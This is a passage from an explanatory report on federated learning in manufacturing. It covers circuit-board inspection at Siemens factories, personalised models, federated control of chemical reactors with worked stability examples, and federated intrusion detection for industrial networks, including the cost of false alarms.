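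The figures also do not show what the factories gained by training together. The rise from 84% to 98% is relative to an earlier version of the federated model. A model trained at one factory might also have improved over that time, as engineers adjusted it and more data came in. According to the white paper, the federated model clearly outperformed centralised training after fine-tuning, though a central model would have been better at the start. *Federated Learning Strategies for Enhanced Quality Inspection Processes in Manufacturing Industry*, a doctoral thesis (Hegiste, 2026), lists the project as having no comparison with local models. Without one, nobody outside the companies can tell whether Amberg benefited from Erlangen's data.

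### The centrally trained system at Erlangen

Erlangen has another inspection system that does not use federated learning. AWS's *Siemens Electronics Factory Erlangen Reduces Machine Learning Deployment Time by 80%* (2024) describes how the factory photographs boards to check that every component is in place before soldering. The factory sends the images to Amazon's cloud, trains the models there and sends the trained models back to computers on the factory floor.

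According to AWS, which sells the cloud service, false calls fell by more than half. Retraining and installing a model now takes about five minutes instead of 30, which helps a factory with up to 1,000 product variants. These results did not come from the federated project, although both systems run their models on the same Siemens software. The figures don't show which system is better, because the systems use different data at different stages of production, and the results are reported as a false-call rate for the AWS system but as F1 and recall for the federated one.

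The central system shows that Erlangen was willing to send production images to an outside company's cloud. In 2025 Siemens also formed an alliance with machine-tool makers to exchange anonymised machine data, according to Wiley Industry News' *Siemens and machine manufacturers launch data alliance for AI in manufacturing* (2025). Federated learning is therefore one of several options for the company, and is most useful where the data cannot leave the site.

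### Shared and local parameters

Three years after the white paper, Siemens was more open about the weaknesses of a single global model. Its article *General, yet specific* (June 2026) explains that Erlangen and Amberg make similar products, but their production lines differ in layout, temperature profile and local environment. A model that works best in Erlangen may therefore be second-best in Amberg. The Chinese factories, which the article still describes as future locations, would differ even more.

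The company's answer is a patented form of personalised federated learning, which it calls parameter-selective. The factories share the parameters that describe basic patterns of error, while each keeps the parameters that describe its own conditions. If $\theta$ stands for the shared parameters and $\phi_k$ for those that stay at factory $k$, training of this kind looks for the values that minimise

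$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(\theta, \phi_k),$$

where $F_k$ is factory $k$'s average error, $n_k$ its number of samples and $n$ the total. The server averages only $\theta$.

A small invented example shows why this can help. Suppose a model gives each board the score

$$u\,d + 0.1\,|T - T_k|,$$

where $d$ is the shortfall in solder paste in per cent, $T$ is the board's peak temperature in the oven and $T_k$ is the normal peak at that factory. The model flags any board that scores above 1. Training at Erlangen gives $u = 0.10$ and a normal peak of 240 °C, while training at Amberg gives $u = 0.14$ and 250 °C. If both have the same amount of data, ordinary averaging gives each factory $u = 0.12$ and a normal peak of 245 °C, which is wrong for both.

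| Board at Amberg | Score with everything averaged | Score with Amberg's own normal temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 5% too little paste, normal oven at 250 °C | 1.10, flagged | 0.60, passed |
| 2% too little paste, oven too cool at 240 °C | 0.74, passed | 1.24, flagged |

The averaged model makes a false call on the first board and misses the problem with the second. The personalised model avoids both errors, and Amberg's model still learns from Erlangen how much a shortage of paste matters.

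Engineers cannot directly see which parameters in a real neural network describe local conditions. One common solution is to share every layer except the last, which turns the patterns the network has found into a decision. *FedSelect* (2024) instead proposes choosing the personal parameters during training. This method improved accuracy by an average of more than 2.4% over existing methods on four sets of everyday images. But on one of the datasets, accuracy fell from 38.7% to 34.5% when the researchers allowed more parameters to become personal by raising a setting from 0.5 to 0.8.

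*Heterogeneity-Aware Personalized Federated Learning for Industrial Predictive Analytics* (2026) describes a predictive maintenance method that goes further by giving each client its own complete model. The models estimate how long a machine will run before it fails. A server uses all the clients' models to compute a separate set of reference parameters for each client. Each client then refits its model using its set, and the two steps repeat.

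Every form of personalisation has drawbacks. A new factory starts without local parameters and must learn them from its own data, which may contain few faults. Each factory's model also needs its own test, but this is manageable for a few factories that already test every new version on their own boards.

Siemens gives no results for its method. In June 2026 its researchers in Austria were still testing and refining it in the laboratory, and trials in factories were the next step.

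### When federation beat local training

Studies that compare federated and local training have had mixed results. One of the most useful is *Federated Learning for Predictive Maintenance and Quality Inspection in Industrial Applications* (Pruckovskaja, Weissenfeld and colleagues, 2023). Two of its eight authors worked at Siemens, but it includes unfavourable results as well as good ones.

The researchers trained small neural networks on four datasets. Three were public: artificial records of machine failures, records of faults in Scania trucks, and records of hard drive failures in data centres. The researchers divided these among simulated sites. The fourth came from STIWA, an Austrian automation company, and covered 4,281 gearbox parts. Engineers had cut parts up or broken them to judge the quality of their laser welds. The parts came in four variants, and each variant acted as one site.

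The study used the F-beta score, a version of F1 that can give more weight to recall when a missed fault is worse than a false alarm. The table shows selected results.

| Data, and how the sites differed | Sites | Centralised | Local | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine failures, random division | 5 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Machine failures, random division | 15 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Machine failures, different measurements | 5 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
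| Truck faults, unequal amounts of data | 30 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Hard drives, random division | 3 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Hard drives, random division | 20 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Gearbox parts, four variants | 4 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Federation helped most with the hard drives when there were 20 sites. Each site then had too little data to train a good model alone, but the sites' data were similar, so their models averaged well. With only three sites, the local models were about as good as the shared one. Federation did worst on the machine failures when the researchers gave each site a different range of measurements. A site would then have performed much worse with the shared model than with its local one.

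The gearbox result is the most relevant to circuit boards, because it involves a real product in several variants. FedAvg did no better than local training, and the best of three other ways of combining the models reached only 0.64. The centralised score of 0.70 suggests that data from one variant can improve predictions for others, but that averaging the models did not capture this benefit. Pruckovskaja and colleagues suspect that this was because the variants' data differed, since not every variant had all 138 measurements. They also chose the network and its training settings to suit centralised training, which may have put the other methods at a disadvantage.

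A University of Erlangen-Nuremberg study, *Improving THT-AOI Image Classification through Federated Learning* (Rachinger, Thielen and colleagues, 2025), used images of solder joints where a component's wire passes through a hole in the board. The network examined only joints that automated optical inspection (AOI) had flagged, and separated real defects from false calls. Federated training performed about as well as centralised training and removed 23.6% of the false calls on average, while letting through 1.0% of the defects.

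This was 12.1% better than local training in relative terms, so the local models removed about 21% of false calls. For every 1,000 false calls, federation would spare operators about 25 more checks than local training would. This gain may not apply to every company, because the test set combined images from several manufacturers and each local model had to judge other companies' joints as well as its own.

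The choice of test set made an even larger difference in Hegiste's experiments on USB ports. Each of the three clients had its own design of USB stick and its own type of defect: stickers on the port, damage from pliers, or rust. On 3,060 test images from all three, the federated model was right 99.84% of the time and the centralised one 99.90%, a difference of two images. By the thesis's counts, the local models were right between 53% and 66% of the time, but they did well on their own sticks. A factory that makes only one design would gain little from a model that also recognises its partners' products.

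Another of Hegiste's tests is closer to the problem at Siemens, where new variants of a factory's own product keep arriving. One client had images of blue model truck cabins with two types of windscreen, and the other had images of red cabins with two different types. Hegiste tested each local model on cabins of its own colour with the two types it had not seen. The local models reached a mean average precision of 0.83 and 0.97. The federated model improved on both clients' results for their own product, reaching 1.00 in each case, because the other client had trained on those windscreens.

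Some of the thesis's results seem too favourable to federation. In a test with four clients and several network designs, the federated models sorted cabins by windscreen type with 97% to 99% accuracy, while centralised models trained on the same images reached only 34% to 81%. Pooling the data should not make a model that much worse, and it did not in the USB test. The most likely explanation is that the centralised models were poorly trained. All these experiments used trusted clients and demonstration objects, such as 3D-printed cabins, rather than products from a working factory.

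Together, these studies suggest that a factory gains from federation if it has few examples of its own, or if it will soon handle products and faults that already appear in its partners' data. The partners' data must also be similar enough for averaging to work. Erlangen and Amberg plausibly meet these conditions, since they make similar boards in many variants, but Siemens has not published the comparison that would confirm this.

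### What an inspection error costs

A false call wastes an operator's time. A missed fault costs more, because the factory may find it only after adding more parts to the board, or a customer may find it when a machine stops. Estimates of the difference vary widely. Pruckovskaja and colleagues report that business analysts put the cost of a missed fault in a gearbox part at three times that of a false alarm, while the study assumed 50 times the cost for the Scania trucks.

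If a model that filters the AOI's false calls at Rastatt had the same rates as the solder-joint model, a rough calculation gives the following results. Of every 10,000 boards, the AOI would flag 3,900 good ones and 100 faulty ones. The model would spare operators about 920 checks and let one faulty board through. That is worthwhile if the missed fault costs less than 920 manual checks, which seems likely for a board that faces further tests, but not for one whose failure could injure someone.

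The factory can also limit the damage from a bad model. It can hold a doubtful board until someone has looked at it, and the operators' verdicts on flagged boards provide labels for testing the next version. But nobody checks the boards that the model clears, so the factory needs to inspect a random sample of them. Otherwise, its records will show fewer missed faults than there were.

Control is harder than inspection because, as in driving, each output affects what happens next. An inspection model's result for one board does not change the next board, so engineers can test a new model fairly on stored data. If a controller sets an oven too hot, the readings that follow may be unlike any in the stored data. The controller's output also has to take effect before anyone can check it.

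## Chemical plants and the sharing of control policies

Records of temperatures, pressures and flows can reveal how a company makes a chemical, so companies are reluctant to pool them. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Framework for Distributed Chemical Process Optimization* (Pipattaratonchai and Aueawatthanaphisut, April 2026) reports training a shared model on data from three plants without pooling it. It is one of the few studies in this field to give results for more than one plant.

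### A yield model for three plants

The model is a neural network that predicts product yield. Each plant had a file of time-stamped readings from normal operation, and the network could use a sliding window of recent readings to follow changes in the process. Training took 40 rounds of FedAvg with secure aggregation. The researchers also adjusted each plant's weight in the average for data quality, but only slightly. With equal amounts of data, the three plants would have had weights of 34.5%, 33.3% and 32.2%.

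The table shows the mean squared error on test data, where lower is better.

| Plant | Local | Federated | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78.2 | 28.7 | 32.8 |
| B | 165.7 | 36.2 | 40.1 |
| C | 83.6 | 41.8 | 66.7 |

The paper does not state whether the yields are percentages. If they are, federated learning reduced the typical error at Plant B from about 13 percentage points to 6. Pipattaratonchai and Aueawatthanaphisut suggest that Plant B gained most because it had little data of its own, but they give no sample counts for any plant.

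The paper also emphasises that the average error fell from 2,369 to 48 in the first five rounds and ended at about 36. Much of that fall may show only that the model learned roughly what a normal yield is, because an untrained network usually outputs numbers near zero and so starts with a huge error. A better test would compare the model with a forecast that always gives the plant's average yield. The paper lists $R^2$, a score that makes this comparison, among its measures but reports no values for it.

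There are other reasons to treat the results cautiously. The federated model beat the centralised one at every plant although both learned from the same data, so the centralised model may have been poorly trained, as with Hegiste's truck cabins. The paper does not give the size or structure of the network. One passage describes numerical comparisons as "deferred to future experimental studies", yet they appear a page later. The acknowledgements thank a partner for data from a single production facility, but the abstract describes three separate plants. If the researchers divided one facility's data into three, the study has the same weakness as the simulated factories described earlier.

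Despite the word "optimization" in the paper's title, the model only predicted yields from stored data. The paper leaves using the model in process control to future work.

### Predicting, recommending and controlling

A yield prediction is useful because laboratory results can take hours. A wrong prediction gives the operator a misleading number until the laboratory corrects it, but the error does not change the process.

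Recommending a setpoint, the target value for a control system, is harder. The model has to estimate what would happen if the operator changed something, and even a model that predicts accurately can get this wrong. Suppose operators raise the reactor temperature whenever the raw material is poor. The records will then show low yields at high temperatures, and a model without data on raw material quality may recommend cooling the reactor, which would lower the yield further. An operator who understands the process can reject that advice or try a small change first.

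When a model controls a plant, its output directly moves a valve or changes a heater's power. The main requirement is then stability, meaning that a disturbance dies away instead of growing. Low prediction error on stored data does not guarantee stability.

Many chemical plants use model predictive control, in which the controller uses a model of the process to forecast the effects of possible actions and chooses the best one. These plants could share the process model and let each site work out its own actions, or they could share the controller itself, also called a policy, which turns readings directly into actions. Averaging controllers can fail even when every site sends a perfect one.

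### Averaging two controllers

Suppose two reactors, A and B, each have to hold a target temperature. Let $x$ be the deviation from the target and $u$ the control action. Both reactors follow

$$x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t) + b\,u(t), \qquad u(t) = -k\,x(t).$$

Without control, a deviation grows by 20% at each step, as it might in a reaction that produces its own heat. The number $b$ is the strength of the control action's effect, which is 1 at A and 0.2 at B, perhaps because B has a smaller valve. The gain $k$ is the controller's only parameter. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

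$$x(t+1) = (1.2 - bk)\,x(t),$$

so the deviation dies away if the factor $1.2 - bk$ lies between −1 and 1.

Trained separately, the controllers would have gains of $k = 1.2$ at A and $k = 6$ at B. Each gain makes its own plant's factor zero, so any deviation disappears in one step. With equal amounts of data, FedAvg would return the average, 3.6. B's factor would then be 0.48, which is stable, so engineers who tested the new controller only at B would notice nothing wrong. A's factor would be −2.4, so a deviation of 1 °C would become −2.4, 5.8, −13.8 and 33.2 °C over the next four steps, unless a valve reached its limit or the safety system shut the reactor down.

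Plant A is stable for gains between 0.2 and 2.2, and plant B for gains between 1 and 11, so any gain between 1 and 2.2 keeps both stable. An average of the two plants' best gains, weighted by the amount of data from each, would fall in that range only if A had more than 79% of the data.

The table compares three ways of choosing a shared gain. Its last two columns give the sum of squared deviations after a 1 °C disturbance, ignoring control effort. Each plant's own best gain would score 1.

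| Shared gain | A's factor | B's factor | Total at A | Total at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6, the average of the two gains | −2.4 | 0.48 | Grows without limit | 1.3 |
| 2.0, designed for the average $b$ of 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 1.84, chosen for the lowest average total | −0.64 | 0.83 | 1.7 | 3.2 |

Averaging the process models and then designing a controller works here, but averaging the controllers does not. However, both plants perform worse with either of the stable shared gains than with their own, and A can tolerate less change in $b$. With a gain of 2, A becomes unstable if $b$ rises by more than 10%, for example after someone cleans a heat exchanger. With its own gain of 1.2, A could tolerate a rise of 83%. A form of personalised federated learning would avoid this loss, with the plants sharing their estimate of the growth factor, 1.2, while each keeps its own $b$ and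 calculates its own gain.

Even if the plants are identical, averaging can fail when a controller handles more than one variable. Suppose one controller turns the deviations $(x, y)$ into $(4y, 0)$ at the next step, while another turns them into $(0, 4x)$. Each removes any disturbance in two steps. Their average gives $(2y, 2x)$, so the disturbance doubles at every step.

### When a shared controller is safe

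The main theory concerns the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard problem in control engineering. Each plant $i$ has several measured variables, collected in a vector $x_t$, and follows $x_{t+1} = A_i x_t + B_i u_t$. The controller is $u_t = -K x_t$, where $K$ is now a table of gains. Its cost is the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \left( x_t^\top Q\, x_t + u_t^\top R\, u_t \right),$$

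where $Q$ and $R$ set the penalties for deviations and control effort. If $K$ does not stabilise the plant, the cost is infinite. The average cost over all the plants is therefore finite only if $K$ stabilises every one of them.

In *Model-Free Learning with Heterogeneous Dynamical Systems*, Wang, Toso and colleagues (2023) use this property in FedLQR, a method that does not require knowledge of $A_i$ or $B_i$. One round works as follows.

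1. The server sends every plant a gain that already stabilises all of them.
2. Each plant runs short trials with slightly altered gains and records their costs. From these it estimates which changes would lower its cost, and it takes a few small steps in that direction.
3. The server averages the plants' changes and applies them to the shared gain.

The clients in the reactor example sent finished controllers, which had drifted far apart. In FedLQR, the steps must be small enough to keep each plant's gain close to the shared one and inside the safe range. The proof shows, round by round, that a gain that starts in this range stays there after the next update.

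Wang and colleagues assume that any two plants' $A$ matrices differ by at most $\epsilon_1$ and their $B$ matrices by at most $\epsilon_2$, and that both limits are small. They also assume that the plants have the same $Q$ and $R$, that every variable is measured, and that someone can supply a first gain that stabilises every plant. With high probability, every gain that the server sends out or a plant reaches during local training then stabilises all the plants. After enough rounds, plant $i$'s cost satisfies

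$$C_i(K) - C_i(K_i^*) \le \epsilon' + 2\,\mathcal{B}(\epsilon_1, \epsilon_2),$$

where $K_i^*$ is the plant's own best gain. More training reduces $\epsilon'$, but the term $\mathcal{B}$, which comes from the differences between the plants, remains. It disappears only if the plants are identical.

The benefit of joining is that each of $M$ similar plants needs only about $1/M$ as many trials as it would alone. A plant that can run enough trials of its own would get a better controller by training alone, or by starting from the shared gain and adjusting it.

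Two small examples in the paper show why the plants have to be similar. In one, two plants follow $x_{t+1} = x_t + \beta u_t$ and $x_{t+1} = x_t - \beta u_t$. No shared gain stabilises both, however small $\beta$ is, because an action that corrects one plant pushes the other further away. This could happen if the same signal opened a heating valve at one site and a cooling valve at another. In the other example, the control actions have the same effect, but the plants' own behaviour differs too much for any shared gain to work. No shared gain would work for the reactors either if B's $b$ fell below about 0.09.

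It is hard to know in advance whether a group of plants is similar enough for FedLQR, because theamount of difference it permits depends on properties of the plants that the method is designed not to need. Kanakeri, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism in *Harnessing Data from Clustered LQR Systems*, pointing out that without models it is difficult to verify that a shared stabilising controller exists.

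Differences between parameters can also be a poor guide to whether systems can share a controller. Stamouli, Toso and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient Bounds in Multitask LQR*, simulated six inverted pendulums with different lengths, masses and cost settings. A single controller worked well on all of them, keeping each pendulum's cost within 0.15 of its own optimum. Yet a measure of dissimilarity based on parameter differences came to 2.3 million, which would suggest that sharing could not work. Stamouli and colleagues' own measure, which compares how the systems behave with the shared controller running, stayed below 3. However, calculating it requires a model of each system, so companies would have to reveal information that they may have joined a federation to protect.

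Kanakeri and colleagues' method sorts the plants into groups during training and learns one controller for each group, so no single controller has to suit every plant. The plants within a group must be identical, but the groups can differ from one another in any way. The method distinguishes groups by the lowest cost that each plant can achieve. This could be a problem for reactors A and B if the cost function penalises control effort only lightly, because both can then remove a disturbance in one step and their lowest costs are almost equal. Putting plants in the wrong group can produce a controller that destabilises them.

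The problem is much easier if the plants differ only in how strongly random disturbances affect them. *Personalized Rollout Allocation for Federated LQR Policy Optimization under Heterogeneous Process Noise*, a 2026 paper, shows that all the plants then have the same best gain, so sharing a policy does not worsen their control in the long run.

### Where real plants differ from the theory

Sensors in real plants rarely measure everything that matters. A reactor may have temperature sensors but no continuous measurement of the concentrations inside it, and its readings contain noise. *Multitask LQG Control* (Toso, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier assumptions as restrictive and extends the theory to noisy, partly measured plants. The controller uses past readings and actions in place of the missing measurements. The method still requires linear plants and a starting controller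 that stabilises all of them.

Chemical processes are usually nonlinear. A linear model can describe one well near its normal operating point, but less well during start-up or a change of product. Processes also change as catalysts age and deposits build up in pipes, while the theory treats $A_i$ and $B_i$ as fixed. Plants that are similar enough to share a control policy may therefore not be similar enough a few months later.

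The trials FedLQR learns from are another obstacle, because each plant must run from random starting conditions with deliberately altered gains. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, each estimate used five trials of 15 steps, and training took many estimates. On a real reactor, one trial could take hours and spoil the product. Engineers could run the trials in a simulator instead, but the guarantee would then apply only to the simulated plant.

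Stability is also a weaker property than safety. In a stable system, a deviation eventually dies away, but the pressure could exceed the vessel's limit before it does. The LQR cost function penalises large deviations without forbidding them, so a plant would still need a separate safety system.

Poor communication can be more dangerous here than when training an inspection model, because the plants run each new gain as part of training. Hashempour, Nozari and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Federated Learning with Relay-Assisted Aggregation in IIoT Networks*, describe how metal surroundings and obstructions weaken factory radio links, so updates arrive late or out of date. Rostami, Talebi and Kia (2026), in *Resilient Federated LQR over Noisy and Lossy Uplinks via Scalar Communication*, warn that corrupted updates can push the shared gain out of the safe range.

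Rostami and colleagues propose sending many small messages instead of one large one. Each contains a single number that summarises part of the update, and the server can still estimate the update if some are lost. They prove that, with high probability, every shared gain remains stabilising if enough messages are sent for the quality of the link and the other conditions hold. The proof relies on messages from the server always arriving. The researchers tested the method on computer models of underwater vehicles.

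### Tests on physical equipment

Reinforcement learning extends the trial-and-error approach to controllers that are too complex for LQR, such as neural networks. No test of federated reinforcement learning on physical equipment appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. An earlier paper, *Federated Ensemble-Directed Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), includes experiments with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. The paper's method learns from recorded data, so the robot does not have to experiment during training.

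More recent work on robot navigation, such as *Beyond Easy Clients* (2026), relies on simulation. Proposals for industry often limit what the learned controller can do. *Federated Residual Reinforcement Learning for Collaborative Robot Skill Learning in Industry* (Abuibaid, Hegiste and colleagues, 2025) gives the need for stable controllers as one reason industrial use is rare. In residual reinforcement learning, the learned part only adds a correction to a conventional controller. Ghane, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) propose federated reinforcement learning for deciding when to reheat hot-water tanks in shared heating systems. They combine it with action masking, which removes forbidden actions from the controller's choices.

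The closest physical tests use imitation learning, in which a robot learns to copy human demonstrations. In *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning…*, Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained policies that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. On 40 simulated tasks, the best federated policy succeeded 97.5% of the time, against 97.0% for its centralised equivalent. Two other policies had lower success rates when federated than when centralised (91% against 96.75%, and 75.25% against 90%).

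Duan and colleagues then tested the best policy on low-cost robot arms that stacked coloured cubes, in separate experiments with two and three sites. They used six tasks with 50 demonstrations each, and an operator judged whether each attempt succeeded. Centralised training still performed better on the real arms, which Duan and colleagues attribute to differences in calibration between sites. Arms of the same model may respond differently to the same command, much as reactors A and B do to the same control action. This problem did not appear in the simulation because all its tasks used the same robot.

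*RoboFL* (2026) also tested federated policies on a real Franka robot arm, with tasks such as stacking cups and pouring water. The policy chose target joint positions, and an operator set up the objects, started each trial and reset the arm afterwards. A chemical plant cannot be reset this way, so a controller that makes a mistake has to recover from the conditions it has created.

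## Detecting intrusions in industrial control networks

An attacker who reaches a plant's control network can send false commands to a pump or falsify the readings operators see. Industrial equipment can stay in service for 30 years, and older protocols such as Modbus, which controllers use to read sensors and set valves, do not check who sent a command. Lamberts, Wolsing and colleagues (2023) describe intrusion detection as a way to protect such equipment without replacing it. A detector watches the network traffic or the sensor readings and alerts staff to anything suspicious.

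### Why plants might train a detector together

A detector learns from examples, but a single plant has few documented incidents and almost no labelled attack data (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026, *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*). The same shortage motivated an influential earlier model (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2021, *DeepFed*). But operators are reluctant to pool their recordings of control traffic, because these can reveal production rates and settings and would show an attacker which controllers a plant has and how they communicate.

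How much one plant can learn from another depends on the attack. A flood of messages that overwhelms a controller looks similar at most sites. A command to open a valve fully may be routine at one plant and dangerous at another, so a shared model is less likely to help detect when it is an attack.

Some detectors learn from labelled examples of both normal traffic and attacks. Others learn only what is normal, often with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record $x$ and then tries to reconstruct it as $\hat{x}$. It reconstructs unfamiliar records badly, so plant $k$ raises an alarm when

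$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 > \tau_k .$$

If the plant sets the threshold $\tau_k$ so that 99.9% of its normal records fall below it, about 0.1% of normal records will cause false alarms, as long as the plant's behavior doesn't change.

A federation can train either kind of detector in the usual rounds if every plant first converts its traffic or readings into records with the same list of measurements. After training, each plant tests the model on its own data, sets its own alarm threshold and runs the detector locally.

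### A 2026 detector with encrypted updates

*Towards Securing IIoT* (Poorazad, Benzaïd and Taleb, 2026) describes a detector trained on labelled data. The model for its gas pipeline data takes 18 measurements from a record, passes them through layers of 54 and 20 units, and assigns the record to one of eight classes. It processes each record separately, whereas DeepFed combined a convolutional network, which finds local patterns, with a gated recurrent unit, which carries information from one record to the next.

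Both systems encrypt the parameters with the Paillier scheme. Multiplying two encrypted numbers $E(a)$ and $E(b)$ gives $E(a+b)$, so the server can add up the clients' parameters without reading them. In the 2026 system, a trusted third party gives every client the same private key for decrypting the result. The server and outsiders don't have the key, so they can't read an update, but a client that intercepted another client's update could decrypt it.

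The system's main novelty is how it chooses clients. All clients take part in the first tenth of the rounds, while the server records each one's training time, communication time and amount of data. Slower clients and those with more data get higher scores, and the server drops any client that scores above a threshold for the remaining rounds. This speeds up training, but it could exclude the plant with the most attack records.

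Poorazad and colleagues tested the system on three public datasets (Gas Pipeline, WUSTL-IIoT and Edge-IIoT), which they divided among up to 100 simulated clients. The mixture of attacks was the same for every client in some tests and differed between clients in others. The table compares the system with ordinary synchronous training, with encryption used in both.

| Dataset and division | Accuracy, new system | Accuracy, synchronous | Rounds to target, new system | Rounds to target, synchronous |
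|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas Pipeline, same mixture | 93.3% | 91.8% | 67 | 360 |
| Gas Pipeline, different mixtures | 91.3% | 87.5% | 230 | 700 |
| WUSTL-IIoT, same mixture | 99.7% | 99.0% | 8 | 55 |
| WUSTL-IIoT, different mixtures | 99.9% | 99.5% | 8 | 400 |
| Edge-IIoT, same mixture | 96.6% | 95.5% | 20 | 25 |
| Edge-IIoT, different mixtures | 91.2% | 87.7% | 96 | 116 |

The target for each dataset was slightly above the accuracy of a centrally trained model, so federated training lost little or no accuracy once it had run long enough. The main accuracy comparison stopped after ten rounds, which probably explains why some scores in the table are below the targets of 94.6%, 99.8% and 98.5%.

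The other four baselines were an asynchronous method and three that wait for only some of the clients. All five were therefore federated, and none was a detector trained on one client's data alone. The paper reports accuracy, precision and F1, but no false-positive rate.

The reported savings in data transmission also call for caution. On the Gas Pipeline data, traffic fell from 3.6 to 0.66 megabytes. Under the paper's formula, those figures are consistent with a federation of 40 clients in which only about four continued after the first round. The formula also assumes that encryption does not enlarge the model, but with a common 2,048-bit key, Paillier encryption turns each four-byte parameter into 512 bytes unless the software packs several together. Without packing, the Gas Pipeline model would grow from 9 kilobytes to about 1.2 megabytes.

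### Accuracy, communication and privacy

*Balancing the trilemma* (Pinto, Donoso and Gutierrez, 2026) surveys federated anomaly detection in systems that join computing to physical equipment. It describes a trade-off between detection accuracy, communication and privacy, where improving one usually worsens the others. Adding noise to the updates protects privacy but can hide the faint patterns that reveal an attack. Encryption avoids the noise but requires more computing and larger messages. A more complex model may detect more attacks, but its updates are larger.

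The survey illustrates these choices with results from individual systems. One combined noise with encryption and had a reported accuracy of 97.31%, with about 10% more computing time. Another combined noise with a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. It needed only 5.5 megabytes of communication but added a delay of 100 milliseconds. Because the systems and tests differed, these results do not show which choice is better.

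The trade-off is also less strict than the word "trilemma" suggests. Paillier encryption preserves the sums, so it should not affect accuracy. In Poorazad and colleagues' tests, their system's accuracy with and without encryption differed by at most two percentage points, in either direction. Noise can reduce accuracy without making the messages larger.

Pinto and colleagues also warn that cryptographic methods can be too slow for control loops with deadlines of milliseconds. A federated detector uses these methods to protect updates during training, but the finished model checks traffic without them, so they don't delay detection.

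A modest processor can easily run the Gas Pipeline model, which has about 2,300 parameters and needs roughly as many multiplications per record. Training and encryption require much more computation. Poorazad and colleagues caution that their system may need more processing power, memory and energy than embedded controllers and low-power sensors can provide, and that encrypted updates could overload slow industrial links. They give no measurements from such devices. In their test of client selection, they simulated differences in speed with random delays, using values of 1 to 5 for fast clients and 6 to 10 for slow ones.

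Pinto and colleagues find that researchers generally give little attention to training and running models on the devices themselves. A plant can avoid much of the problem by running the detector on a separate computer that receives a copy of the network traffic. An overloaded detector would then fall behind without slowing the controllers.

### How researchers test detectors

According to Pinto and colleagues, many studies rely on outdated or synthetic data, and few test their detectors on physical equipment or over long periods. One of the real deployments they cite was at a bank rather than an industrial site.

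Lamberts and colleagues found a similar problem in their review of 609 papers on industrial intrusion detection, most of which were not about federated learning. The papers used an average of 1.3 datasets each. Only a third used any public dataset, mostly Gas Pipeline or SWaT.

The Gas Pipeline data come from a miniature system with a pump, a valve and a pressure sensor. In the version that Lamberts and colleagues describe, 28% of the messages are attacks, and the same attacks recur with small variations. If researchers split such data at random, near-copies of an attack can end up in both the training and test data. The test then measures whether the detector recognises attacks similar to those in its training data, which is easier than recognising new ones.

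The SWaT dataset contains sensor and actuator readings from a small but working water treatment plant, recorded every second for 11 days. The last four days included 36 attacks. About 12% of the test records are from attacks, according to *SRLR* (2025), a paper on attacks against industrial controllers. That share is useful for research but far higher than operators of a normal plant would expect.

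Here too, splitting one dataset among clients produces simulated plants that are too alike. For example, Nijsse and colleagues divided the SWaT record into ten periods, so all ten clients had the same tanks, pumps and sensors.

Scores can mislead even when the data are realistic. Suppose a test contains one attack that lasts five hours and nine that last two minutes each. A detector that flags every record of the long attack and misses the other nine attacks has a recall of 94% if researchers count records, but 10% if they count attacks.

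*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) provides a rare comparison between a simulator and a real facility, though it did not use federated learning. The study trained 11 detectors on normal data from a simulated chemical process and from a 143-channel sodium test loop, then altered the recordings to imitate attacks.

With the false-positive rate limited to 0.1%, the better of two neural networks flagged 90% of the affected records when the simulated attack made a control loop unstable, but only 1% on data from the real loop. For slow sensor drift, the figure fell from 100% to 10%. Detection rates fell much less for simpler statistical methods, and the best of them still flagged every affected record in both cases. None of the detectors caught an attack that replayed old, normal readings.

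One process is simulated and the other is not, but they also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of simulation. It still gives a reason to doubt that a neural network's high benchmark score will carry over to a plant. This doubt applies to the federated detectors described above, which are all neural networks.

### How many false alarms a day

A detector that checks one record a second makes 86,400 decisions a day. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it raises

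$$86{,}400 \times 0.01 = 864$$

false alarms on a day with no attack. Checking less often reduces the number, as in Blakely's study, where the detectors worked with one sample every 30 seconds.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day, one record a second | False alarms a day, one record every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 864 | 29 |
| 0.1% | 86 | 3 |
| 0.01% | 9 | 0.3 |

At five minutes per alarm, an operator would need 72 hours, or nine eight-hour shifts, to check 864 alarms. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) puts the limit at hundreds of false alarms a day, beyond which a system is almost unusable even if it detects attacks well.

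Accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose the same plant is under attack for one minute in a day, and the detector flags 57 of those 60 records along with about 863 normal ones. Its accuracy is 99%, yet 94% of its alarms are false. On test data in which 28% of the records are attacks, only about 3% of the same detector's alarms would be false. Precision measured on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision in a plant.

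Software can group neighbouring alarms into one incident, so 864 flagged records might mean far fewer interruptions. It can also wait for three suspicious records in a row before raising an alarm, which adds a delay of two seconds. If errors were independent, that would reduce false alarms to about one every 12 days. But a pump start or a change of product can make many consecutive records look unusual, so real errors tend to cluster and the improvement would be smaller.

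### Alerting an operator or isolating equipment

An operator who receives an alert can compare the reading with another instrument or ask whether a technician is working on the machine. The main danger of frequent false alarms is therefore fatigue, which also affects circuit board inspectors.

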